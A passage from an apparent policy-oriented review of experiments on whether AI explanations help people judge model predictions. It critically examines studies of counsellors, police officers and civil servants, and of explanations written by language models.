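Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Compared with predictions alone, explanations improved performance by 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and by 0.11 in those that raised some concerns. In the low-risk studies, the gain was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The advantage over having no help didn't show this pattern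 and was, if anything, larger in the studies with a lower risk of bias.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 and examples of similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Results varied between studies, though five of the 68 comparisons with predictions alone accounted for most of the variation. Explanations may therefore do much more good or harm in a few settings than they do on average.

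The meta-analysis covers performance, not trust, and a higher score doesn't prove that people have become better judges of the model. Some of the pooled gain could come from people following a good model more often, as in the invented example of 100 districts. Haag also left out tasks in which people estimate a quantity, as most economic forecasters do.

### Ranges instead of single values

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with quantities, which tested a newer form of counterfactual. A user given an ordinary counterfactual might learn that the model would value a house €50,000 lower if its living area were 92 square metres. An interval counterfactual instead gives a range for each input, such as 88 to 96 square metres, so the user learns a little more about how the model behaves.

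The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model trained on synthetic data that imitate the Dutch housing market. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the true price. For the next 20, they guessed both the price and the model's prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether the model's estimate or their own would count toward their score, and a better score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

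People who saw interval counterfactuals estimated the first 20 prices more accurately than people who saw no explanations, and later chose the model more often. Röber and colleagues treat the first result as better understanding and the second as trust shown in behaviour. Neither SHAP scores nor ordinary counterfactuals produced a statistically significant improvement on either measure.

This doesn't establish that intervals are better than the alternatives, although Röber and colleagues say so. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, and ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance on the first measure (p = 0.079). Better price estimates are also doubtful evidence of understanding. Participants could see the model's prediction and generally made larger errors on their own than when they relied on it, so copying it more closely would also have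 improved their estimates. The groups did equally well on a more direct test of understanding, in which they had to guess what the model would predict.

The greater trust disappeared when the researchers hid three of a house's ten inputs, and every group then chose the model most of the time. The model performed equally well throughout, so we can't tell whether the interval group would have trusted a worse model less. Relying on the model was sensible in this experiment, but under Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition, that isn't enough to make the trust warranted.

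### Two earlier warnings

Two experiments from 2021 had already given reasons for doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of simple or complex models, and either showed or hid how the models worked. People who could see how a two-input model worked were better at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of its predictions. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, attribute this last result to information overload.

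In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. The AI's help raised people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

AI systems have improved enormously since 2021, but these results concern how people read explanations, and more recent experiments have found similar problems.

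### A discriminatory model with an impressive dashboard

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that nobody should trust. They used records of 20,000 law graduates who took the US bar exam in the 1990s, and made the model predict that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone passes would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the discriminatory rule also made the predictions less accurate.

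The researchers then varied how much information came with the predictions. The first group saw a candidate's profile, the model's decision and the name of the prestigious university where its developers worked. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus short profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's grades and other characteristics with other candidates'. The information was all accurate but didn't show how the model reached its decisions. The profiles of similar candidates, for instance, gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model would have failed every Black man.

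Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those who saw the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they still followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. Twelve of the 28 people in that group noticed a possible problem with race or gender, fewer did so in the other groups, and no participant in any group worked out the model's rule.

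Information like this works as a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no reason for the prediction. Correll and colleagues call it "trust junk". The experiment was small, and the effect on perceived fairness was weaker than the effect on agreement, with a significant difference only on the question about fairness across races. The experiment also can't show that real explanations mislead people in the same way, because the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed that the model used race and gender.

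On the VIEWS data, a program that always predicts no deaths would be right 87.5% of the time. A conflict model that a briefing describes as 90% accurate may therefore be only slightly better than this naive forecast. Readers of rare-event forecasts can judge the improvement only if the naive forecast's score appears beside the model's.

### Giving up a right answer

Correll and colleagues recorded only people's final judgements. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, also recorded people's first answers, so they could see when the model changed someone's mind.

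Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was priced above or below $15,000, saw a model's answer, and then made a final decision. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was wrong on half of the cars. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right. On average, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve cars and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times, so they ended with about 0.4 fewer correct answers than they had before seeing the model's advice.

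To find out why, Matschak and colleagues asked participants how transparent and competent the system seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Overall, participants who found the system more transparent made more harmful switches (a coefficient of +0.173). The statistical model splits this link into three parts. With the other two ratings held constant, participants who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.255). But they also rated it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both ratings went with more harmful switches, adding 0.211 and 0.217 to the overall link. Transparency seems to help people catch errors but also to make them less inclined to look for them.

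The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Participants were randomly assigned to see the SHAP charts or not, but their ratings of the system's transparency and competence were not randomized. They gave these ratings after the task, so people who had often deferred to the system may have called it competent because they had deferred to it. Seeing the charts correlated only weakly with making harmful switches (0.105), and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what accompanies over-reliance than of how explanations affect it.

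### Following the model less

Bauer and colleagues found that explanations can have the opposite effect. In their experiment, 607 people played an investment game with real money. An investor started with 10 units and could keep them or lend them to a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid the loan and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were people who had earlier decided whether they would repay. A model predicted their decisions from ten personal characteristics, including patience, gender and competitiveness, and was right about 70% of the time.

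All the investors saw the model's predictions for 20 borrowers, and about half also saw LIME bars showing which characteristics had counted for or against repayment. Investors with explanations went against the prediction 27.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for those without. (One sentence in the paper describes this as more rubber-stamping, but by these figures it is less.) Bauer and colleagues also paid investors for good guesses about the model's accuracy. Those with explanations put it at 70.6% on average and those without at 71.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the explanations changed how often investors followed the model without noticeably changing how accurate they believed it to be.

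The bars changed how much attention investors gave to the borrowers' characteristics. They usually showed that competitiveness mattered most, and investors who saw them gave it more weight in their own decisions. These investors also gave more weight to patience and gender, and less to agreeableness, which the model hardly used. According to Haag's summary, the same team found in a later article that such shifts led to worse decisions.

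Some of these changes lasted when the investors judged the initial borrowers again without the model. Those who had seen explanations still gave competitiveness, patience and gender more weight than before, but agreeableness returned to its original weight. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, with people keeping only the changes that suited their existing beliefs. That interpretation rests mainly on agreeableness, however, and people did lastingly reduce the weight they gave to openness, which the model also treated as unimportant. The lasting changes appeared mostly among investors who thought the model was right at least 75% of the time.

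An analyst who reads the same bar chart every month may likewise absorb the model's ranking of what matters. This could be useful if the ranking reflects something real. But an economist who has learned from the model that oil prices drive unemployment can no longer provide an independent check on it, so her agreement with a forecast would be weaker evidence than it looks. She might also remember the bars that fit her own theory of inflation, such as those for wages, and forget the ones that contradict it.

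### Forecasting hospital beds

Most of these tasks involve separate people or objects, whereas policy analysts usually work with series that develop over time. *Should a machine be trusted?* (Jenytin, 2021), a master's thesis at Aalto University, comes closer to their work. Its participants forecast whether the number of occupied intensive-care beds in a state would exceed a given threshold at any time in the next seven days. An early-warning unit faces much the same kind of question when it judges whether violence is likely to pass a certain level.

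Each participant made ten forecasts, saw what an automated system predicted and then made a final forecast. A control group saw only the system's predictions. The others also saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual or a simpler explanation that Jenytin calls evidence-based. Jenytin first tried to recruit people who worked in healthcare administration. A pilot on a crowd-work platform attracted none in five days, so the final 258 participants were crowd workers from many occupations. Such difficulty in recruiting may partly explain why experiments with professionals are so scarce.

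The table gives the average trust rating on a scale from 1 to 5, adjusted for differences between the groups' members. It also shows how often people switched to the system's forecast after first disagreeing with it.

| Explanation | Trust rating | Switched to the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 62% |
| SHAP | 3.93 | 50% |
| Evidence-based | 4.05 | 60% |
| Counterfactual | 4.19 | 57% |

People who saw counterfactuals rated the system highest but followed it less often than people who saw no explanation. The differences in how often people followed the system were not statistically significant overall, and only the counterfactual and SHAP groups' ratings differed significantly from each other. People's general willingness to trust automated systems, which Jenytin measured separately, accounted for far more of the variation in ratings than the explanations did. An agency that surveyed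 its staff could therefore learn more about their attitudes to automated systems than about the quality of its explanations.

It is also unclear whether switching less was a mistake. The system was right in only six of the ten tasks, and participants had no record of its past accuracy. Those who switched in fewer than half of their disagreements scored an average of 13.1 out of 20, compared with 11.5 for those who switched more often. Jenytin suggests that the SHAP charts might have helped people notice the system's weaknesses. The charts might equally have been too hard to read, because each one used a separate colour for every past value of every input. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

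### Why people follow wrong predictions

Explanations led people to follow a model more often in some of these experiments and less often in others, so a theory of over-reliance has to account for both. According to one theory, people see charts, statistics and a university's name in an explanation, conclude that the developers were competent, and never use the content to judge the prediction. If this is right, irrelevant material should persuade people as well as relevant material does. Explanations should also lead people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and to believe that the model is more accurate.

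The bar-exam experiment fits this theory very well, and so does the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The investment game fits it badly, since explanations didn't raise people's estimates of the model's accuracy and made them follow it less, possibly because Bauer and colleagues had told everyone how well the model performed in tests. People who know a model's record have less need to guess its quality from its appearance. If so, explanations should influence an analyst with access to past forecasts and their errors less than they influenced participants in the bar-exam experiment. But the hospital-bed experiment also fits the theory badly, because participants had no information about accuracy, yet the most detailed explanations produced the lowest trust.

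Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against what they expect to gain. A simple way to write this is that a person checks when

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

where *p* is the chance she gives that the prediction is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is what catching it would save her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose an analyst thinks that one forecast in five is wrong, that a check would catch half of the errors, and that each one she catches saves ten hours of later work. A check then saves her one hour on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 10). If it takes two hours, she will sensibly skip it. If an explanation cuts the time to half an hour, checking becomes worthwhile.

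Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. An AI suggested which exit a person could reach, and an explanation could highlight the route. Easily readable explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where checking the answer without help took a lot of effort. They made little difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer anyway. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to read and how much money people could earn.

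On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance only when they make errors easier to find. This fits Haag's small average gain, because feature attributions often don't make errors much easier to find, but many other theories would fit that result too. The view also fits the poor results of the crowded SHAP charts. The bar-exam result is harder to explain, because irrelevant charts don't make checking quicker and so should have had no effect. Defenders of the theory could reply that the extra material made checking slower. Correll and colleagues did include so much detail partly to overwhelm people.

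*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyzed two experiments on loans and job applicants, comparing feature attributions for the case at hand with explanations of the model's general rules. It also considered need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When a prediction was wrong and the model had marked it as uncertain, people who enjoyed thinking less copied the error less often if they saw attributions rather than general rules, while people who enjoyed it more copied it more often. This result counts against the simplest version of the theory that explanations help when checking takes little effort. People who enjoy thinking presumably find checking less of a burden, so they should benefit most from details about an individual case.

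The result comes from only 133 decisions and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.041). Cau and Spano report that copying fell from about 28% to 11% in one group and rose from 17% to 24% in the other, but their regression table implies much higher rates for the job applicants. This analysis also had no comparison group without explanations. The result is still a reason not to assume that thoughtful readers are safe, since someone who studies the details closely may build a convincing story around a wrong prediction.

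Both theories can apply at once. Suppose the analyst's charts look so professional that she thinks only one forecast in twenty is wrong. A check would then save her a quarter of an hour on average, so she would skip even the half-hour check. The explanation has made checking easier but has also convinced her that it isn't worth doing. Matschak and colleagues describe something similar with their competence ratings, which correspond to a lower *p*. Their responsibility ratings correspond to a lower *L*, since a person who blames the system for a mistake has less to lose by missing it.

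An experiment could distinguish between the theories by giving some people real explanations and others placebo explanations of the same length, while telling everyone how accurate the model has been. If both groups followed the model equally often, the content of the explanations would hardly matter. The rerun of the fraud study came close to this design but had too few analysts to settle the question.

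The more hopeful part of the cost theory is harder to apply to policy forecasts. A person can see at once whether a route highlighted through a maze is right, but an economist can't tell from a long bar for wages whether inflation will rise. The bar may help her find an error that is already visible in the data, such as the Canadian government deposits that moved to a different payment stream. To find out whether the model has given wages the right weight, she would need to study how its earlier forecasts turned out, and a shorter or more attractive chart doesn't make that faster.

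## What happened when public officials were given explanations

Officials know things about their cases that crowd workers don't, which could help them catch a model's mistakes. But they also have firm views about what keeps people out of work or where burglars run, and an explanation may persuade them mainly because it matches those views. Researchers have tested explanations on employment counsellors and police officers. A related experiment tested how civil servants respond to unexplained advice from an algorithm.

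### The employment-agency experiment

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes an experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a European public employment agency where counsellors could keep or replace a model's rating of each new jobseeker. The model used 95 inputs to rate the risk of staying out of work for a year or more, and counsellors scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six inputs that had most influenced the model's rating, according to their SHAP values. A high rating came with the six inputs that had raised the estimated risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each.

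The researchers suspected that counsellors would feel more confident when the explanation listed things they already considered important. To identify those things, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the counsellors' final ratings from the jobseekers' characteristics, and raised its penalty until only seven were left. Three concerned age, and the others were the end of a previous contract, a social integration subsidy, earlier suspensions of a subsidy, and previous long-term unemployment. The researchers then counted how many of the seven appeared among the six inputs in each explanation. For centres without explanations, they used the inputs that the screen would have shown.

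Comparing cases with many and few matches at the explanation centres alone wouldn't be enough, because some jobseekers are easier to rate than others. Comparing the two sets of centres wouldn't be enough either, since staff at some centres may simply give higher scores. A difference-in-differences calculation deals with both problems by subtracting twice:

$$(\bar C_{E,4+}-\bar C_{E,0})-(\bar C_{N,4+}-\bar C_{N,0})$$

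Here *C̄* is average confidence, *E* stands for centres with explanations and *N* for centres without them. The labels 4+ and 0 stand for cases with at least four matching inputs and cases with none. The paper's regression gives these averages:

| | No matching inputs | Four or more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.878 | 3.734 | −0.144 |
| Explanations | 3.628 | 3.768 | +0.140 |
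| Difference | −0.250 | +0.034 | 0.284 |

At centres without explanations, counsellors were 0.144 points less confident in the matching cases, while at centres with explanations they were 0.140 points more confident in them. Wan and colleagues attribute this 0.284-point gap to confirmation bias.

In the table, counsellors with explanations were only 0.034 points more confident than counsellors without them when four or more inputs matched, but 0.250 points less confident when none matched. Almost nine tenths of the effect therefore comes from counsellors losing confidence when they saw unfamiliar reasons, and the rest from gaining confidence when they saw familiar ones.

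The effect also shrinks to 0.078 points when the comparison includes cases with one match, and to 0.028 when it includes those with two as well. Judging by the standard errors, cases with no match appear to make up only a few percent of the cases with two or fewer, so the explanations probably changed confidence very little for most jobseekers.

This outcome also measures confidence, not accuracy. A counsellor who became less sure of a wrong rating after seeing strange reasons for it would have been reacting sensibly.

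### What counted as a match

The seven characteristics may not accurately reflect what counsellors believed, because the regression used ratings they gave after seeing the model's. A counsellor who always kept the model's rating would appear to agree with it completely. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that the ratings are close to the counsellors' own judgement because counsellors were responsible for them.

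Their second measure avoids the problem by looking at when counsellors overrode the model. Counsellors tended to raise the risk rating of people who were not EU citizens, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries and people with nine years of schooling, among others. When counsellors raised a rating and at least two such characteristics appeared in the explanation, those given explanations were about 0.18 points more confident than those without them. When fewer than two appeared, they were 0.09 points less confident. The difference between the two effects was 0.265 points, and this time most of it came from a real increase in confidence.

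This result is more troubling than the main one because it suggests that an explanation can make officials more confident in a decision to rate foreigners as higher risk. But it covers only the cases in which counsellors chose to raise the rating, and the explanations may have changed which cases those were.

Calling these cases confirmation is also problematic, because the formula counts a characteristic as matching whenever it appears on both lists, even if the counsellor and the model disagree about its effect. Counsellors can raise only low or medium ratings, and for a low rating the screen showed only inputs that had lowered the risk. If foreign citizenship was one of them, the case counted as a match even though the explanation contradicted the counsellor's belief.

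### Six centres and twenty assignments

Wan and colleagues used a randomisation test to check whether chance could explain their results. If explanations had no effect, counsellors would have given the same scores whichever centres received explanations. A researcher can therefore reassign the explanations among the centres on paper, recalculate the effect each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the one observed.

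There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the real assignment produced the largest effect of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20, so a valid test at the level of centres can't give a p-value below 5%. Wan and colleagues shuffled individual cases instead, and the effect was below 0.093 in 99% of the shuffles, which makes the observed effect of 0.284 look overwhelming. But shuffling cases treats each one as if the researchers had assigned it separately. If a manager at one centre had told staff to give low scores to unusual cases, hundreds of scores would have moved together, and this would have shown up in the test as an effect of explanations.

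Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres are unlikely to explain the results, because the effect was larger when the compared cases differed more in their number of matches. But all three comparisons use the same matching cases from the same six centres, and the comparison cases overlap, so one centre with its own way of scoring unusual jobseekers could have produced the whole pattern. The result is a good reason to suspect that beliefs affect how officials react to explanations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

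### When the explanation contradicted the counsellors

The later paper from this experiment, *The Duet of Representations*, examines accuracy. In December 2021, Wan and colleagues collected data on who had become long-term unemployed and used them to check the final ratings of 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk. In the experiment, 79 counsellors received explanations and 77 did not.

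This time the researchers looked for disagreement between the model and the counsellors over whether a characteristic raised or lowered the risk of long-term unemployment. Using only the centres without explanations, they identified the characteristics that went with a high rating from the model and those that led counsellors to change a rating. College education stood out because the model associated it with higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to lower the ratings of graduates.

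Counsellors with explanations were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors without them when college education was not among the six displayed inputs, and 13.9 points less often when it was. These figures adjust for the model's risk score and the quarter in which the person registered. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came when counsellors overrode the model. When college education was displayed, explanations were associated with a 19-point drop in accuracy where counsellors overrode the model's rating and a 7-point drop where they kept it.

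Wan and colleagues think the display drew attention to the disagreement and away from everything else. Suppose a counsellor sees that having a degree has raised a woman's predicted risk. The counsellor finds this absurd and lowers the rating, giving little thought to the woman being 58 and already out of work for months. Without the explanation, the counsellor might have considered the whole case.

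The counsellors' belief about graduates seems to have had some basis. At centres without explanations, ratings that counsellors changed were generally right 43 percentage points less often than ratings they kept, but in the college cases the gap was only 16 points. Counsellors may have known which graduates would find work, or the model may have overstated the risk for graduates in general. With explanations, the gap in the college cases grew to about 28 points. The explanations may therefore have made counsellors worse at using knowledge the model lacked, and that knowledge is the main reason for keeping a person in the process.

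Confidence didn't always match accuracy. In the college cases, counsellors who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident with explanations than without, although the ratings they kept were right somewhat less often. Those who overrode the high rating were about 0.06 points less confident with explanations.

This result depends on the same six centres and on just one characteristic, which the researchers picked out from the data. Everyone in the study was looking for work shortly before or during the pandemic, when counsellors' expectations about graduates may have been less reliable than usual. Wan and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the period of the experiment and accept that counsellors' beliefs could improve decisions in other circumstances. The ratings may also have affected the outcomes. If a high rating got someone a training place and then a job, that rating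 would appear in the data as a mistake.

The two papers can label the same screen in opposite ways. The first includes college education among the characteristics that led counsellors to lower a rating, so displaying it beside a high rating counts towards a match. The second treats the same display as a conflict. The second label makes more sense because it takes account of what the explanation showed the counsellor about the person's risk.

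### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen varied explanations and agreement separately, which the employment agency could not do. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch police officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing). In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two places where the officer could wait to cut off the suspects.

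The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would normally choose. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway in fast cars. The system then recommended at random either the place near the motorway or the other one, with or without a reason. A typical reason was that robbery suspects often flee along the motorway.

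The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officials trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it agreed with their professional judgement (p = 0.003). Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328). Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations do, but their data leave room for doubt. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations is −0.13 to 0.40 points, and its upper end is slightly above the estimated effect of agreement. The averages suggest that explanations may have helped a little when the advice went against officials' judgement, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

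Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. This doesn't show that trust changed their decisions, because an officer who already preferred the motorway would approve of advice to go there and would have gone anyway.

Selten and colleagues describe the officers as prone to confirmation bias. But trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own judgement can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that an officer picks the better of two places with probability *a*, that the system does so with probability *b*, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, the chance that both are right is

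$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If an officer and the system are each right 70% of the time, the chance that they are right rises to 84% when they agree. When they disagree, the system's choice has only a 50% chance of being right. An officer who trusted the system equally in both situations would be ignoring what she knows. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the officers gave their own experience too much weight.

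The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, and an explanation could in principle help an official judge whether they are. The model's agreement gives her little new information if it reached its rating from the same facts as she did, and more if it used different ones. The counsellors' relative confidence, however, was higher when the model's inputs were the ones they already used. This is partly defensible, since familiar inputs can also be a sign that the model hasn't made a silly mistake.

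### Choosing where to patrol

The police survey used single-sentence explanations. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested much fuller ones with 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 crowd workers. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of the debate about the European Union's AI Act.

Participants read investigation notes, chose a place on a map for police to patrol, saw a simulated AI system's choice, and then made a final decision. They did this eight times, with three minutes for each choice. One group saw no explanation. The others saw an explanation as text, a chart or both. It gave the weight of each factor, the system's confidence, the reasons for its uncertainty, and whether a similar case existed.

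No format improved appropriate trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues measured in several ways, including whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. The retired officers who saw text and charts together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats. But the 12 officers were divided among four formats, so this compares about three people with nine. Mehrotra and colleagues sometimes call the increase significant, but they report no statistical test for the officers. Among the 180 crowd workers, the formats made no clear difference to trust.

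The design of the task gave explanations little chance to work. The researchers decided in advance which four of the eight rounds the system would get right. They also classed the rounds by whether the system had a lot of data on the area or only a little, and it was right in two of the four rounds in each group. Even a participant who worked out exactly how much data the system had would have learned nothing about whether to follow it.

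The investigation notes were more useful. They pointed to the right place in all four rounds where they described the participant as having long experience of the area, but in only one of the other four. A participant who followed the notes in familiar areas and the system elsewhere would have been right in six of the eight rounds. On average, the retired officers were right in about four, no better than if they had always accepted the system's choice, and the crowd workers in about three. The experiment shows that people missed a pattern that would have helped them, but it is weak evidence about explanations of a system whose reasons are related to its accuracy.

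In written comments, half of the officers said they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the system's recommendation. One said that AI "does not possess human intuition and experience". Twelve crowd workers said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the system's recommendation because working out whether it was right took too much effort. This fits the theory that people skip a check when they expect the effort to outweigh the benefit.

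### Civil servants after a scandal

Trust in a model can also depend on events unrelated to the forecast. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands that included no explanations. They varied only the supposed source of the advice and, in the second and third experiments, the name of the person it concerned.

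Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

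Most people believed the written evaluation. In two experiments with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 10.5% did when it came from consultants. The researchers had expected people to defer to the algorithm but found no evidence that they did. Among 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants, so the officials trusted the algorithm's score less than an identical score from consultants.

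The civil servants took part in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to select people for investigation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains the officials' caution. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller (6.9% versus 8.8%) and could have been due to chance.

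The scandal may also have changed how the teacher's name affected decisions. In the second experiment, members of the public followed a low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when she had a Dutch one. This is weak evidence of prejudice because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname. The two groups differed in occupation as well as in when they were tested, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scandal.

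The distrust may have been reasonable as a general attitude, since the officials had just learned how badly a public algorithm could go wrong. But it was hardly a response to this algorithm, whose stated accuracy was higher than most real systems achieve. If an agency introduces a forecasting model soon after such a scandal, trust could be low whatever explanations it provides. In calmer times, trust could be high without being any better founded.

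### From frontline officials to analysts

Only some of these studies test explanations, and they measure different things.

| Study | Officials | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 156 employment counsellors | Explanations, by job centre | Confidence, and accuracy against real outcomes |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | Explanations, and whether advice fitted officers' judgement | Trust, and whether officers followed the advice |
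| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired police officers | Format of explanations | Trust, and accuracy against invented answers |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,345 civil servants | Source of advice and teacher's name, but not explanations | Whether they followed the score |

None of these studies tested people who judge recurring forecasts of inflation, unemployment or conflict. The counsellors provide the most relevant evidence, because they were doing their own jobs with a real model and the researchers could check what happened afterwards. But counsellors differ from policy analysts in ways that could make explanations either more or less useful.

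An analyst usually has more time than a counsellor, who rates a person during registration, or a police officer, who may have minutes to choose a position. An economist, for example, can spend days on a quarterly forecast. She could look up the data behind an odd-looking bar, rerun the model or compare it with another one, so she might investigate a surprising explanation that a counsellor would simply reject. But she could also use the time to build a better argument for the forecast she wanted.

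A counsellor learns from talking to the jobseeker, whereas an inflation economist gets much of her knowledge from the same wage and price statistics that the model uses. She and the model are therefore more likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation for the police officers suggests. The Sudan desk officer may be better placed than the economist if she hears from people in the country before the fighting appears in any dataset.

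The groups probably differ most in the feedback they get. The counsellors never learned which of their ratings had been right, so they could not find out that their reaction to "college education" was making their decisions worse. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Analysts fall between the two, depending on how far ahead they forecast.

A counsellor also decides on a rating herself, while an analyst often writes a briefing for somebody else to act on. The analyst may want an explanation partly so that she can defend the forecast to a minister, and reasons that fit the ministry's existing view are easier to defend. Whether an explanation confirms that view could then affect which forecasts reach the minister, even if it never changes what the analyst privately believes. The experiments measured individual judgements, so they can't show how strong this pressure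 is.

An agency could test its own analysts by choosing at random each month which countries' forecasts come with explanations. It would record each analyst's estimate before and after she sees the forecast, and later compare both with the outcome. Every analyst would work both with and without explanations, so the test would avoid the problem of having only six job centres without needing dozens of offices. The main weakness is that the test may understate what explanations do, because an analyst who learns from one country's explanation that the model relies on recent deaths will remember it when she reads another country's forecast without an explanation.

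## Explanations written by language models

The counsellors and police officers in those studies saw short lists, charts or sentences. An agency can now have a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, write a paragraph about each forecast instead. A paragraph is easier to read than a bar chart, but the language model adds another step between the forecasting model and the reader.

### From attributions to prose

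A narrative explanation usually takes three steps. A forecasting model makes a forecast, SHAP divides it among the inputs, and a language model turns both into prose. For a household's electricity use next week, SHAP might give +0.23 for last week's use, −0.15 for the time of year and +0.08 for a public holiday. The language model then writes that heavy use last week raised the forecast, the season lowered it, and the holiday raised it slightly.

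The language model can also add claims that the forecasting model's output doesn't contain. In the first hunger example, food prices added 30 points to the forecast. A language model might write that the risk is high because poor families can no longer afford staple foods. This may well be true, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge and not from the forecasting model. An analyst who reads a bar chart has to infer a cause from the predictor herself, whereas the paragraph does it for her. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about Sudan, so it could probably write a convincing explanation whether the forecast was 4,300 deaths or 400.

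### What the quality scores measured

For *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 such texts to find out what makes them good. They used four forecasting models, three language models and eight ways of wording the instructions. Some texts used SHAP values, some used LIME coefficients, and some used no attributions. All were about the electricity use of one household near Paris in three particular weeks.

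Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, then scored each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it accurately reported the information its writer had received, whether a lay reader could understand it, whether an expert would find it technically sound, and whether it would help someone judge the forecast. The table gives the average scores, excluding one forecasting model that had no attributions to compare.

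| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Lay readers | Experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |
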